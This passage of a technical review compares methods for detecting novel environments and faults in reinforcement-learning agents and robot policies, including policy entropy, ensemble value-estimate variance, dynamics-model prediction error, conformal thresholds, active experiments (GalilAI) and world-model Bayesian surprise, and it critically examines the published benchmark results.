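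The trained policy may have received a low score because it played some of the new levels well, in which case low entropy was appropriate and the labels were too strict. Sedlmeier and colleagues leave open how entropy behaves when a policy generalises. They also tested only PPO, whose training often includes an entropy bonus.

Work on robots that learn by copying demonstrations has dealt more directly with situations that have several good actions. These robots often use generative policies, which sample a short sequence of future movements, called an action chunk. Suppose half of the sampled movements go to −1 and half to +1, each with a spread of 0.05. Their variance is about 1, the same as for movements scattered evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, but their entropy is 2.1 nats lower. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) therefore measures the entropy of action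 chunks rather than their variance, so that a diffuse cloud of movements counts as more uncertain than two tight clusters, which represent a clear choice between two options.

Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes another approach, STAC, which checks whether overlapping action chunks remain consistent over time. *Failure Prediction at Runtime* objects that this score typically rises when a robot settles on one of several valid options. To detect novelty, its own method supplements entropy with a second detector that works on the policy's internal representation of the camera image, where differences indicate failure better than differences in the raw image do.

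### Spread among value estimates

A value network estimates *Q*(s, a), which without an entropy bonus is the expected sum of discounted rewards after the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. It outputs one number per action, and the number's size is not a measure of how much data the estimate is based on. Detectors therefore compare several estimates of the same value. Estimates of 50, 52 and 54 have a variance of 2.7. Estimates of 22, 52 and 82 have the same average but a variance of 600, which suggests that the training data did not determine the value.

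The aim is to measure *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as the agent gathers more. No amount of data removes *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment, such as a coin toss. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) builds on earlier findings that epistemic uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training data. If so, the spread of value estimates is an indirect density score.

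There are two common ways to get several estimates. *Dropout* randomly switches off some of a network's neurons at each training step. If the switching continues after training, the same state gives a slightly different value on each pass. With *T* passes giving values ŷ₁, …, ŷ_T, the uncertainty is their variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y)\approx\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^{\,2}-\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t\right)^2$$

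A *bootstrap ensemble* instead trains several networks, each on a different random portion of the data. A version that needs less computation shares the early layers and gives each member only its own output layer, or head. The heads' predictions should be similar where the data determine the value and differ elsewhere. But if the shared layers turn a strange state into the same internal features as a familiar one, every head outputs its usual value and the variance stays low.

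Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues compared the two approaches on a grid of 12 by 4 squares. In training, the agent started in the left half and had to get past a wall to reach a target in the right half. It lost 1 point per step and gained 100 at the target. The test environment swapped the two halves. The networks received separate maps of the agent, the target and the walls. Two networks used dropout, with ten passes per estimate. One had a fixed dropout rate, and the other (*concrete dropout*) learned a rate for each layer. Two others used ten bootstrap heads, each trained on a fifth of the data on average. One of these also added the output of a fixed random network to its own outputs. Its heads learn to cancel the random part where they have data, but not necessarily elsewhere.

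Over 10,000 training episodes, both bootstrap networks became less uncertain in the training environment and were consistently more uncertain in the swapped one. The random network widened the gap. The dropout networks' uncertainty sometimes grew with training, and at some stages it was higher for familiar states than for unfamiliar ones. This can happen with fixed dropout because it switches off neurons at a constant rate, so the spread need not shrink as data accumulate. Concrete dropout should have solved this but didn't, and Sedlmeier and colleagues could not tell whether the method or their environment was responsible.

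The test was small, and it compared average uncertainty over 30 runs, which does not show how often the method would misjudge a single step. The novelty was also unusually clear. The target had never appeared in the left half during training, so the inputs for those squares of the target map had always been zero and their weights had never been adjusted. Using those weights for the first time could easily have made the estimates spread out.

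### A wider comparison of dropout and ensembles

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) tested dropout, an ensemble and DropConnect (a variant of dropout that switches off connections instead of neurons) on standard tasks. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, in Pendulum it swings a pole upright, and in Pong it plays the arcade game from screen images. They changed gravity, masses, lengths and forces in CartPole by factors of up to ten, and the physics of Pendulum by factors of up to twenty. For Pong they added noise, blur or pixelation to the images.

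They concluded that ensembles work best. But their main tables give each method's best trial out of five, and the averages in the appendix are noticeably lower:

| Task and change | Method | Best AUROC | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, pole 4 times as long | Ensemble | 0.993 | 0.883 |
| CartPole, pole 4 times as long | DropConnect | 0.987 | 0.880 |
| CartPole, gravity 8 times as strong | DropConnect | 0.992 | 0.824 |
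| CartPole, a quarter of the force | Dropout | 0.780 | 0.712 |
| Pendulum, gravity 5 times as strong | Dropout | 0.727 | 0.661 |
| Pendulum, gravity 5 times as strong | DropConnect | 0.602 | 0.586 |
| Pendulum, pole a tenth as long | Ensemble | 0.619 | about 0.60 |

The ensemble and DropConnect score almost the same on the one CartPole change for which both have results. Dropout's CartPole results come from other changes, so they can't be compared directly. The ensemble scored lowest on Pendulum, but those results also come from different changes. The ensemble's clearest advantage was on Pong with moderate motion blur, where its best trial reached 0.910 and DropConnect's reached 0.707. At the milder noise levels the benchmark reports, DropConnect scored higher, in one case by 0.712 to 0.656. The ensemble varied less from trial to trial on CartPole, which matters to an operator who can't keep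 retraining until a good detector results.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro also tested detection only in altered environments where the trained agent failed. Operators care most about these cases, but they exclude small faults that have not yet done damage. Some of the changes tested are very large, such as gravity at ten times its normal strength, and even there the ensemble averaged only 0.772 on CartPole.

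### Training critics to disagree

Members of an ordinary ensemble disagree on unfamiliar data only because they started from different random weights or saw different samples. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) introduces UARL, a method that makes disagreement part of the training. Domain randomization varies a simulator's physics so that a policy can cope with a real robot. Engineers must guess how much variation is enough, and testing the guess on hardware can be dangerous. UARL uses an ensemble of *critics*, the value networks that guide the policy's training, to decide when there is enough variation.

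Each critic *Q*ᵢ learns from two sets of transitions. The nominal set *D* comes from the current range of conditions, and the "repulsive" set *D*′ comes from a slightly wider range. Reinforcement learning normally moves *Q*ᵢ(s, a) towards a target yᵢ = r + γQᵢ(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next step. UARL does this on *D* and adds a penalty for matching the target on *D*′:

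$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q_i-y_i)^2\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D'}\left[\exp\left(-\frac{(Q_i-y_i)^2}{2\delta^2}\right)\right]$$

Here λ weights the penalty, and δ sets how far a critic's prediction must be from its target before the penalty fades. The penalty pushes each prediction away from its own target rather than from the other critics' predictions, so high variance depends on the critics erring in different directions.

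Engineers then run the critics on a small set of recordings from the real robot. If the critics' variance exceeds a threshold, the engineers widen the simulator's range, retrain and check again. UARL is therefore mainly used to check a policy before deployment, rather than to raise alarms during it.

Danesh and colleagues tested UARL on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose mass they changed. UARL separated familiar from unfamiliar masses through three rounds of training. Four other methods, whose variance they measured in the same way, did not. PBRL and RORL mixed the two groups, EDAC separated them well after one round of fine-tuning but rarely after the second, and DARL did so only before any fine-tuning. Having several critics is evidently not enough to separate the groups reliably. UARL did have an advantage, because it trained on examples of changed mass, much as the fine-tuned energy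 score trained on unrelated images.

They also tested the method on ANYmal-D, a real four-legged robot, using ten recordings made under a safe default policy. When training in simulation varied the robot's mass by up to 1 kg, the variance exceeded the threshold, so the check blocked deployment. After they widened the range to 3 kg and trained for another 1,000 steps, the variance fell below the threshold. The robot then completed 60-second trials on concrete, carpet and coated terrazzo, including with a 3 kg load. This is good evidence that the approved policy worked, but only running the earlier policy could show whether it would have failed.

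### Limits of scoring the current state

Danesh and colleagues prove, under certain smoothness assumptions, that a change in the physics changes the correct value function. This doesn't support their conclusion that the ensemble's variance will reliably detect the change, because the trained critics still return the same values for the same state and action. If the robot becomes heavier, for example, the variance rises only when the robot reaches unusual states or takes unusual actions.

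The same holds for policy entropy, so these scores share the limitation of Mahalanobis distance and the other marginal-state detectors, even though they come from inside the agent. A critic's output also depends on the action, but not on which state followed.

A value network's overestimates can also lead a robot to choose a bad plan. In Agia's dissertation, a robot plans long tasks by multiplying the Q-values of successive skills, and the product approximates the chance that the whole sequence will succeed. Suppose that three feasible skills have values of 0.9 each, for a product of 0.73. If the network wrongly gives an impossible skill a value of 0.95, a plan that combines it with two of the feasible ones scores 0.77, and the robot chooses that plan instead. The more plans the robot compares, the more likely it is to find such an error. An ensemble can reveal the error if its members disagree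 about the impossible skill, but if they all overrate it, the variance is low and the robot carries out the plan.

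## Detectors that predict the next state

Policy entropy and value estimates do not depend on which state follows an action. A dynamics model *f*, fitted to normal transitions, fills this gap. The detector compares each next state with the model's prediction and scores the error:

$$S_t=\lVert s_{t+1}-f(s_t,a_t)\rVert^2$$

This score can rise as soon as the dynamics change, even if each state on its own still looks ordinary. The model is separate from the agent, so the method works with any kind of policy.

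### Why the model needs the action

Suppose a policy pushes a cart right or left equally often. Each push normally changes the cart's speed by +0.10 or −0.10, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A fault then halves the push to the right, so it adds only 0.05.

A model that receives the action predicts +0.10 for a push to the right. Its error on the weakened push is 0.05, or five standard deviations, and only about one normal push in 1.7 million produces an error that large. A second model does not receive the action and describes all speed changes with a single Gaussian, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.10. The weakened push is half a standard deviation from this mean, while normal pushes are about one standard deviation away. The second model therefore gives the faulty push a lower anomaly score than normal pushes, and its AUROC for this fault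 is close to zero.

A more flexible model that isn't given the action could learn that speed changes cluster around +0.10 and −0.10, and it would then flag a change of +0.05. It would still miss crossed wires that turn every push to the right into a push to the left, because a change of −0.10 is common. If the model is given the action, its prediction for each of those pushes is off by 20 standard deviations.

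Mittag and colleagues explain in their paper on transition irreversibility why including the action generally helps. A model without the action averages over everything the policy might do in a state, and faulty transitions can fall within that range and go undetected. The benefit therefore depends on the policy. If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, the action adds no information. Their policies were nearly deterministic, with only 5 per cent random actions or a little added noise, and including the action raised the average AUROC by only 0.010.

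The model also has to receive the action the policy commanded, which may differ from the action the motor executed. For its stuck-actuator fault, *OOD-RL-Bench* gives the detectors only the commanded action and stores the executed action separately. A model that received the executed action would predict the resulting movement correctly, so the fault would cause no prediction error.

Published detectors vary both the model's input and the way they turn its output into a score:

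| Detector | Source | Model's input | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIQN | Danesh and Fern | Earlier observations | Average distance between sampled predictions and the actual observation |
| PEDM | Haider and colleagues | State and action | Distance between the closest sampled prediction and the actual next state |
| Ensemble disagreement | Mittag and colleagues | State and action | Spread of several models' predictions |
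| Conditional autoencoder | Prashant and colleagues | State and next state | Error in rebuilding the next state |
| ACTI | Mittag and colleagues | Action, with either the state or the next state | Difference between forward and backward likelihoods |

### Sampling possible next states

A single prediction is a poor summary when several outcomes are normal. Danesh and Fern therefore used a *recurrent implicit quantile network* (RIQN), which learns a whole distribution for each sensor reading. Given a level τ between 0 and 1, the network returns the value that the next reading should stay below with probability τ. Its training loss penalises low and high guesses unequally. At τ = 0.9, for example, it penalises a guess that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the output up to a value that the reading exceeds only about a tenth of the time.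 Giving the network random levels produces random samples of the next reading. A memory layer summarises earlier observations, but the network does not receive the action.

With *e* networks and *M* samples from each, the score is the average distance between the samples and the actual observation:

$$A_t=\frac{1}{Me}\sum_{i=1}^{Me}\lVert o_t-\hat o_t^{(i)}\rVert_1$$

Danesh and Fern used five networks with eight samples each. Averaging the distances from the samples to the observed change can hide an anomaly, even when the networks have learned the normal distribution correctly. Suppose the earlier observations do not reveal which way the policy will push the cart, so half of the samples lie near +0.10 and half near −0.10. A normal change of +0.10 is 0 from one half and 0.20 from the other, for an average of 0.10. The weakened push produces a change of +0.05, which is 0.05 from one half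 and 0.15 from the other. That also averages 0.10, so both changes get the same score.

Danesh and Fern tested the method in seven simulated environments with four sensor faults and four dynamics faults in each. They avoided faults that made a robot fall over almost immediately, because a fall is easy to detect and by then the alarm is of little use. They compared RIQN with a version that averages its samples at each step of a longer forecast, a recurrent network that makes a single prediction, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Averaged over the seven environments, the AUROCs for predictions one step ahead were:

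| Model | Sensor faults | Dynamics faults |
|---|---|---|
| RIQN | 0.958 | 0.829 |
| RIQN with averaged samples | 0.974 | 0.823 |
| Recurrent network, single prediction | 0.975 | 0.778 |
| Random forest | 0.844 | 0.774 |

Learning a distribution helped with dynamics faults but not with sensor faults. RIQN's average for sensor faults is low mainly because of Walker2D, where it scored 0.740 and the random forest scored 0.996. In the other six environments, it scored at least 0.979. All four methods predict future observations, so the comparison does not show whether prediction works better than Mahalanobis distance or another classical detector.

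When Danesh and Fern replaced the memory layer with a fixed window of recent observations, the AUROC fell from 0.890 to 0.783 on Acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum, and from 0.865 to 0.798 on Ant. Using five networks instead of one raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.08, depending on the environment. They also tried predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead by feeding each prediction back into the network. This improved detection of slow sensor drift, which barely changes a reading from one step to the next, but made a sensor that suddenly went dead harder to detect.

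RIQN's alarms were much less impressive than its AUROCs. It raised its first alarm 3 to 7 steps after onset on average, but it also flagged 7 to 17 per cent of normal steps. A detector that flags 10 per cent of steps at random would take only about ten steps to raise its first alarm, so much of RIQN's speed may come from frequent flagging. Danesh and Fern themselves consider the false-alarm rate too high for practical use.

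The *probabilistic ensemble dynamics model* (PEDM) of Haider and colleagues includes the action and replaces the average distance with the smallest one. Each of its *M* networks receives the state and action and outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. The detector draws *K* samples from each network and scores

$$S_t=\min_{m\le M,\;k\le K}\big\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat s_{t+1}^{(m,k)}\big\rVert_2^2.$$

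A normal outcome scores low if any sample lands near it, so the number of other possible outcomes doesn't matter. For the cart, the lowest of 100 samples around +0.10 would typically be about +0.075. The weakened push would be about 0.025 from the nearest sample, whereas a normal push would usually be within 0.001 of one.

Taking the minimum also means that greater uncertainty can lower the score, even though an unfamiliar state should raise it. If one network's predictions are very uncertain and its samples are widely spread, one sample may land near a faulty outcome by chance.

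Haider and colleagues considered the existing benchmarks too few and too simple, so they designed their own test scenarios. They report that PEDM detected novelties better than baselines from related fields. Prashant and colleagues got more modest results when they tested PEDM in four environments with altered physics or randomly disturbed actions, where its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.80.

### Disagreement without the actual outcome

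An ensemble of dynamics models can also produce a score without waiting for the next state. As with an ensemble of value networks, the detector measures the spread of the members' predictions around their average s̄:

$$S_t=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\lVert\hat s_{t+1}^{(m)}-\bar s_{t+1}\big\rVert_2^2$$

The formula does not include the actual next state, s_{t+1} without a hat. If three models predict speed changes of 0.099, 0.100 and 0.101 for the cart, their disagreement is the same small number whether the push works, fails or sends the cart backwards. Like the critics' variance, disagreement can reveal the fault only once the agent reaches unusual states or takes unusual actions.

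In Mittag and colleagues' paper on transition irreversibility, one test multiplied every change of state in Acrobot by a constant factor. Disagreement among an ensemble of dynamics models had an AUROC of 0.587, whereas the prediction error of a single, simpler model had an AUROC of 0.868. The ensemble was better trained to represent uncertainty, but only the single model's score used the actual next state.

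Because the detector doesn't use the outcome, it can calculate disagreement before the agent acts, so an operator could block a step into an unfamiliar state.

### Rebuilding the next state

Prashant and colleagues wanted a detector that would notice both altered dynamics and states the agent had rarely met. They used an ensemble of five *conditional variational autoencoders*. The encoder compresses the next state s′ into a set of random numbers *z*, and the decoder tries to rebuild s′ from *z*. Both also receive the previous state *s*. The standard loss for such a network is

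$$\lVert s'-g(z,s)\rVert^2+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid s',s)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big),$$

where *q* is the distribution from which the encoder draws *z*, and KL measures how far that distribution is from plain Gaussian noise. The KL term limits how much information *z* can carry. Without it, the network could simply copy s′ and would rebuild faulty states just as well as normal ones. With it, the decoder must partly rely on what usually follows *s*, so a surprising next state should come back with a larger error.

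The network doesn't take the action as an input, because Prashant and colleagues treat the policy as a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state. With a policy like the cart's, which can push either way from the same state, the crossed wires would again produce familiar pairs of states.

They tested the detector in 2,000 episodes per environment. In 1,000 the environment was unchanged, in 500 they disturbed the actions at random, and in 500 they changed physical parameters such as gravity. The baselines included PEDM and DEXTER, a detector from Nasvytis and colleagues that looks for unusual patterns in a window of observations. The AUROCs for altered environments, averaged over the two kinds of change, were:

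| Environment | Conditional autoencoder | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.762 | 0.648 | 0.657 |
| Ant | 0.814 | 0.799 | 0.671 |
| Pendulum | 0.733 | 0.706 | 0.697 |
| CartPole | 0.747 | 0.691 | 0.706 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 17 per cent comes from LunarLander, where the difference in AUROC is about 0.11. The paper's method also did worse than others in some tests, which is not visible in the averages. DEXTER detected disturbed actions better in the other three environments, for example by 0.829 to 0.768 on Ant. For changed parameters, PEDM was slightly ahead on Pendulum and a DropConnect detector was slightly ahead on CartPole.

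The results give little support to the claim that the autoencoder can detect unfamiliar states that other transition-based detectors cannot. Its AUROCs on such states were between 0.77 and 0.94, but Prashant and colleagues give no scores for PEDM or DEXTER on them, saying that neither was designed to detect them. PEDM's error might well rise in rarely visited states, because its networks had little data from them.

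### What the conformal guarantee covers

Prashant and colleagues set their threshold with *conformal prediction*, a method that ranks a new score among scores from calibration data. They collect the rebuilding errors of all five autoencoders in the training environment and sort them from smallest to largest. The threshold is the error a fraction δ of the way up the list, where the user chooses δ. The detector raises an alarm if all five errors for a transition reach this threshold. They state that this guarantees a true-positive rate of 1 − δ.

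With one autoencoder and δ = 0.05, the threshold is the 5th percentile of normal errors. About 95 per cent of *normal* transitions therefore exceed it and trigger an alarm. The calibration data fix the false-positive rate at 95 per cent. The true-positive rate is also at least 95 per cent if faults tend to produce errors at least as large as normal ones:

$$\mathbb P(R_{\text{fault}}\ge q_\delta)\;\ge\;\mathbb P(R_{\text{normal}}\ge q_\delta)\;\approx\;1-\delta$$

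Here *R* is an error and q_δ is the threshold. Raising an alarm on 95 per cent of all steps at random would give the same guarantee. Setting δ to 0.95 would reduce false alarms to 5 per cent, but the guaranteed detection rate would also fall to 5 per cent.

Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate, and use the ensemble to reduce false positives. But requiring all five errors to reach the threshold also reduces alarms for faulty transitions. If each autoencoder's error reaches the threshold for 95 per cent of faulty transitions, all five might do so for only 75 per cent. The ensemble may still be worthwhile, but the argument no longer guarantees a 95 per cent detection rate.

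The usual conformal guarantee limits false alarms on normal data, but not how many faults the detector misses. It requires the calibration scores and the new score to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank. With 99 calibration scores and a threshold at the 95th smallest, a new normal score has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold.

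Successive transitions in a trajectory are not exchangeable. A lander, for example, touches the ground at the end of its trajectory, and the errors there may be much larger than during the descent. Prashant and colleagues collect calibration errors step by step along trajectories and assume only that the resulting set is large and representative. The false-alarm rate may then be roughly right when averaged over many episodes, but it can be far higher in some phases of an episode than in others.

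Whole episodes fit the exchangeability assumption better. If the policy and the starting conditions stay the same, independent normal episodes are exchangeable. One could then take the highest score from each of 99 episodes and use the 95th smallest of these as the threshold. A new normal episode would have at most a 5 per cent chance of raising any alarm. But 99 episodes supply only 99 calibration scores, no matter how many steps they contain.

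The guarantee cannot extend to unknown novelties. Faulty transitions that were exchangeable with normal ones would be impossible to detect, so a detector is useful only if they are not exchangeable. Guaranteeing a detection rate would take calibration examples of the fault, and the guarantee would then hold only for that fault. For example, when a robot is stuck against a wall, its next state is almost identical to its last one. This may be easier to reconstruct than a normal step, so the errors could fall below any threshold. Zhang and colleagues' proof that no detector can be guaranteed to beat chance without assumptions about novelty also applies here.

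The experiments do not test the guarantee either, because the AUROCs they report do not depend on δ.

### Predicting forwards and backwards

Normal transitions can also produce large prediction errors. Mittag and colleagues note that there may be several normal outcomes, the model may be too small, or the effects of the action may be hard to learn. Their detector, *action-conditioned transition irreversibility* (ACTI), tries to cancel out errors from these causes by making a second prediction backwards in time.

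The forward model predicts the change from *s* to s′, given *s* and the action. The reverse model predicts the change from s′ back to *s*, given s′ and the same action. Mittag and colleagues treat the errors of each model as Gaussian, with a covariance estimated from normal data. This turns the errors into likelihoods, q_f for the forward model and q_r for the reverse one, and the detector takes the difference of their logarithms:

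$$i_t=\log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)-\log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t)$$

If a transition is hard to predict in both directions, both terms are low and the difference should stay near its usual value.

That usual value changes during an episode, so ACTI calibrates each step separately. From a set of normal episodes, it calculates the mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) of the difference at every step number *t*. The calibrated score is

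$$z_t=\frac{|i_t-\mu(t)|}{\max(\sigma(t),\epsilon)},$$

where the small constant ε prevents division by zero. If the difference normally averages 4 at step 300 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 8 or 0 gives a score of 2. The absolute value matters because a fault can move the difference in either direction. Finally, ACTI averages the last 20 calibrated scores, which reduces noise but can delay an alarm.

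In the cart example, the backward prediction can also remove the signal. The forward model predicts a speed change of +0.10, and the reverse model, given the new speed and the action, predicts a change of about −0.10. The weakened push changes the speed by only 0.05, so both models are wrong by 0.05. Each log-likelihood falls by 12.5, so the difference between them hardly changes, although the forward likelihood alone would have revealed the fault clearly.

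The two directions differ more when a transition destroys information. If a cart hits a soft barrier and stops, the forward model can confidently predict a speed of zero, but the reverse model cannot recover the cart's earlier speed. A fault that made the cart bounce would change this relationship. Mittag and colleagues nevertheless recommend using only the forward model, which did at least as well in their tests as using both, so such cases were evidently not enough to justify the reverse model. They suggest that the two models' errors may be correlated, as in the cart example, and that calibrating each step may already correct for much of the difficulty.

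### When an error means only that prediction is hard

Calibrating by step number works if difficult moments come at the same step in every episode. Suppose the cart sometimes crosses gravel, where the usual variation in a push is 0.05 instead of 0.01. An error of 0.05 is normal on gravel but a clear sign of a fault on a smooth floor. If the cart reaches the gravel at a different step in each episode, calibration by step number mixes the two surfaces. A threshold high enough to tolerate the gravel would miss the weakened push on the smooth floor.

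A model that predicts its own variance can treat the surfaces differently. With a predicted mean μ and variance σ², the detector can use the negative log-likelihood,

$$S_t=\frac{(s_{t+1}-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac12\log\sigma^2+\text{constant},$$

which divides the squared error by the variance that the model considers normal in that state. PEDM's networks output such a variance, although its score uses it only to generate samples. ACTI estimates one covariance for all states, so it cannot make this correction.

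Predicted variance is unreliable where the model has little data. In a room the policy never entered in training, a large prediction error may mean that the room behaves differently or only that the model has not learned about it. An ensemble of models can help distinguish these cases. If their predictions agree but the outcome differs, altered dynamics are the more likely explanation. If their predictions disagree with each other, the state is probably unfamiliar. The test fails when the models make the same mistake, which is likely if they have the same design and learned from similar data.

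### Changes that the policy never touches

Prediction error can reveal a change only if the agent does something that the change affects. If the cart's policy never pushes to the left, a broken left motor affects no transitions, and no detector that only observes the agent can detect it. The fault becomes dangerous later, when an obstacle forces the cart to go left.

Less extreme cases are common. One fault in *OOD-RL-Bench* alters LunarLander's movement only when the policy fires the main engine. If the policy did so on 30 per cent of steps, a detector that flagged every affected step and no others would have an AUROC of only 0.65, because the remaining 70 per cent would receive the same scores as steps without the fault.

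In *GalilAI*, Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021) let the agent run experiments instead. In their example, an agent has learned to land an aircraft in various crosswinds. If an engine fails, the agent may attribute the aircraft's behaviour to strong wind and increase the flow of fuel, which could be disastrous. An experienced pilot might instead turn the aircraft from side to side and conclude from its poor response that an engine is damaged.

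GalilAI assumes that training varied some physical factors, such as the mass of a block, and held others constant, such as the condition of a motor. A new mass is acceptable, but a change in a factor that training held constant should trigger an alarm. When a robot fails to lift a block, the agent first finds the training environments that most resemble the new one, which in this case contain heavy blocks. It then looks for a sequence of actions that splits the resulting observations into two clear groups, C₁ and C₂:

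$$\max_{a_{0:T}}\Big[\min_{o\in C_1,\,o'\in C_2}d(o,o')-\max_{o,\,o''\in C_1}d(o,o'')-\max_{o',\,o'''\in C_2}d(o',o''')\Big]$$

The first term rewards a wide gap between the groups, and the other two penalise spread within each group. If the new environment ends up in a group of its own, GalilAI raises an alarm.

Suppose the robot lifts three heavy blocks from training by 2, 3 and 2 cm and the new block by 2 cm, so lifting cannot distinguish the new environment from the others. If the robot swings its empty arm, it might cover 20, 21 and 20 cm in the training environments but only 9 cm in the new one. The gap is 11 cm and the largest spread within a group is 1 cm, so the experiment scores 11 − 1 = 10 and suggests that the problem is in the motor rather than the block.

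Sontakke and colleagues tested GalilAI on a three-fingered robot and on three simulated walking robots, with ten runs for each combination of physical factors. On the three-fingered robot, it produced no false alarms and detected every change in how often the robot received observations. It was less reliable at detecting small changes. For two of the walking robots, it often missed a mass 20 per cent above or below normal, and it had limited success detecting gravity that was close to its usual value.

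Some of the experiments the agents discovered are easy to interpret. One agent let itself fall freely to measure gravity independently of its own mass, as in the falling-body experiments associated with Galileo. Another used its body as a sail to detect wind. Others did headstands, which revealed their mass while avoiding the sideways movement that friction would affect.

For comparison, Sontakke and colleagues trained ensembles of probabilistic dynamics models in the old and new environments and raised an alarm if the models' predictions differed too much. They report that GalilAI was significantly better, but they give the results as grids of detection counts with no overall accuracy, so the size of its advantage is hard to judge.

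Active experiments also have drawbacks that a passive detector avoids. GalilAI needs access to the training environments to repeat each experiment there, and it has to try many action sequences to find a useful one. It classifies a whole environment, so it does not identify the step at which a fault began. Free falls and headstands are harmless in a simulator but could destroy a real robot. An operator could limit the agent to a few safe tests between tasks, but those tests would reveal only faults that affect the movements they include.

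## Detectors built on world models

The dynamics models in the previous section are separate from the agent, but some agents learn a *world model* of their own, which predicts future observations through a compressed internal state, and train their policy on its predictions. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, point out that engineers usually discard the world model after training, although its predictions could serve as a monitor. They assume that situations where the predictions fail are also unfamiliar to the policy, because the world model and the policy learn from the same experience.

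### Two predictions of the same latent

Zollicoffer and colleagues built their detector on DreamerV2, an agent that learns from images. At each step it receives an image, *x*, and forms a *latent*, *z*. The latent is a compact code for the current situation, made up of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. The agent also keeps a *history*, *h*, which summarises everything before the current image. It updates the history from the previous history, latent and action:

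$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

The model assigns probabilities to the latent before it receives the image, giving the *prior* p(z | h), and again afterward, giving the *posterior* p(z | h, x). Because the history h includes the last action, the prior predicts that action's result. Suppose an agent in a grid world holds the right key and chooses to open a door. The prior gives most of the probability to latents that represent an open door. If the image then shows a closed door, the posterior shifts probability to latents that represent a closed one.

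The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are:

$$\mathrm{KL}[P\Vert Q]=\sum_z P(z)\log\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when *P* and *Q* are identical. For example, if a single variable can be "open" or "closed", and the posterior gives "closed" a probability of 0.9 where the prior gave it 0.1, the divergence is 1.76 nats. If both give it 0.9, the divergence is zero.

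Zollicoffer and colleagues call the divergence between posterior and prior *Bayesian surprise*. DreamerV2's training loss already includes this divergence, so training reduces it in the situations the agent encounters.

### The KL bound

The simplest detector would raise an alarm whenever surprise exceeded a fixed threshold. Zollicoffer and colleagues instead use the same world model to calculate a new threshold at every step, because they think choosing a fixed one requires some idea of which novelties will occur.

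To do this, they replace the history with a vector of zeros, h₀, and measure how much the image helps the model when it has no history. Let *P* stand for the full posterior, p(z | h, x). The measure is a difference between two cross-entropies:

$$H\big(P,\,p(z\mid h_0)\big)-H\big(P,\,p(z\mid h_0,x)\big)$$

The cross-entropy H(P, Q) = −Σ P log Q is low when *Q* gives high probability to the latents that *P* favours. It equals the entropy of *P* plus KL[P‖Q]. The entropy of *P* appears in both terms and cancels, leaving a difference between two divergences. The detector raises an alarm when surprise exceeds that difference:

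$$\mathrm{KL}[P\Vert p(z\mid h)]\;>\;\mathrm{KL}[P\Vert p(z\mid h_0)]-\mathrm{KL}[P\Vert p(z\mid h_0,x)]$$

Writing out the logarithms makes the two sides easier to compare:

$$\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\log\frac{p(z\mid h,x)}{p(z\mid h)}\right]\;>\;\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\log\frac{p(z\mid h_0,x)}{p(z\mid h_0)}\right]$$

The left-hand side measures how much the image adds to the history, and the right-hand side measures how much it adds without any history. In a familiar environment, the history already predicts most of what the image shows, so the left-hand side is small. It grows when the image contradicts a prediction based on the history.

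With invented values, the calculation looks like this:

| Step | Surprise | Divergence without history or image | Divergence with the image only | Limit | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 | No |
| Novel | 5 | 6 | 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 | Yes |

At the novel step, surprise rises and the limit falls. The limit falls because the model has never seen the image in this context, so it recovers the full posterior less reliably from the image alone.

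A moving limit can avoid false alarms from ordinary randomness. Suppose the environment regularly tosses a fair coin and shows the result in the image. The toss can't be predicted from the history, so each one adds about 0.69 nats to surprise. The image is just as informative about the toss without any history, so in an ideal model the limit also rises by 0.69 nats and the toss causes no alarm. A fixed threshold would have to be set high enough to allow for this added surprise. At the start of an episode, while the history is still h₀, both sides of the inequality are identical, so even a large surprise does not exceed the limit.

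### What the mathematics guarantees

Zollicoffer and colleagues prove two propositions about the bound, both of which follow almost directly from its definition. The first covers steps where the image makes the history-free prediction worse. The limit is then negative, and since surprise can't be negative, the detector must raise an alarm. The second covers the remaining steps and rearranges the condition for a normal step:

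$$\mathrm{KL}[P\Vert p(z\mid h)]+\mathrm{KL}[P\Vert p(z\mid h_0,x)]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}[P\Vert p(z\mid h_0)]$$

A step counts as normal if the harm from removing the image plus the harm from removing the history is no greater than the harm from removing both.

Neither proposition shows that normal steps satisfy this condition or that novel steps violate it. An appendix considers an ideal world model that has learned the true probabilities and whose history predicts the latent perfectly. Surprise is then zero, and the condition holds as long as the image alone is evidence for the right latent.

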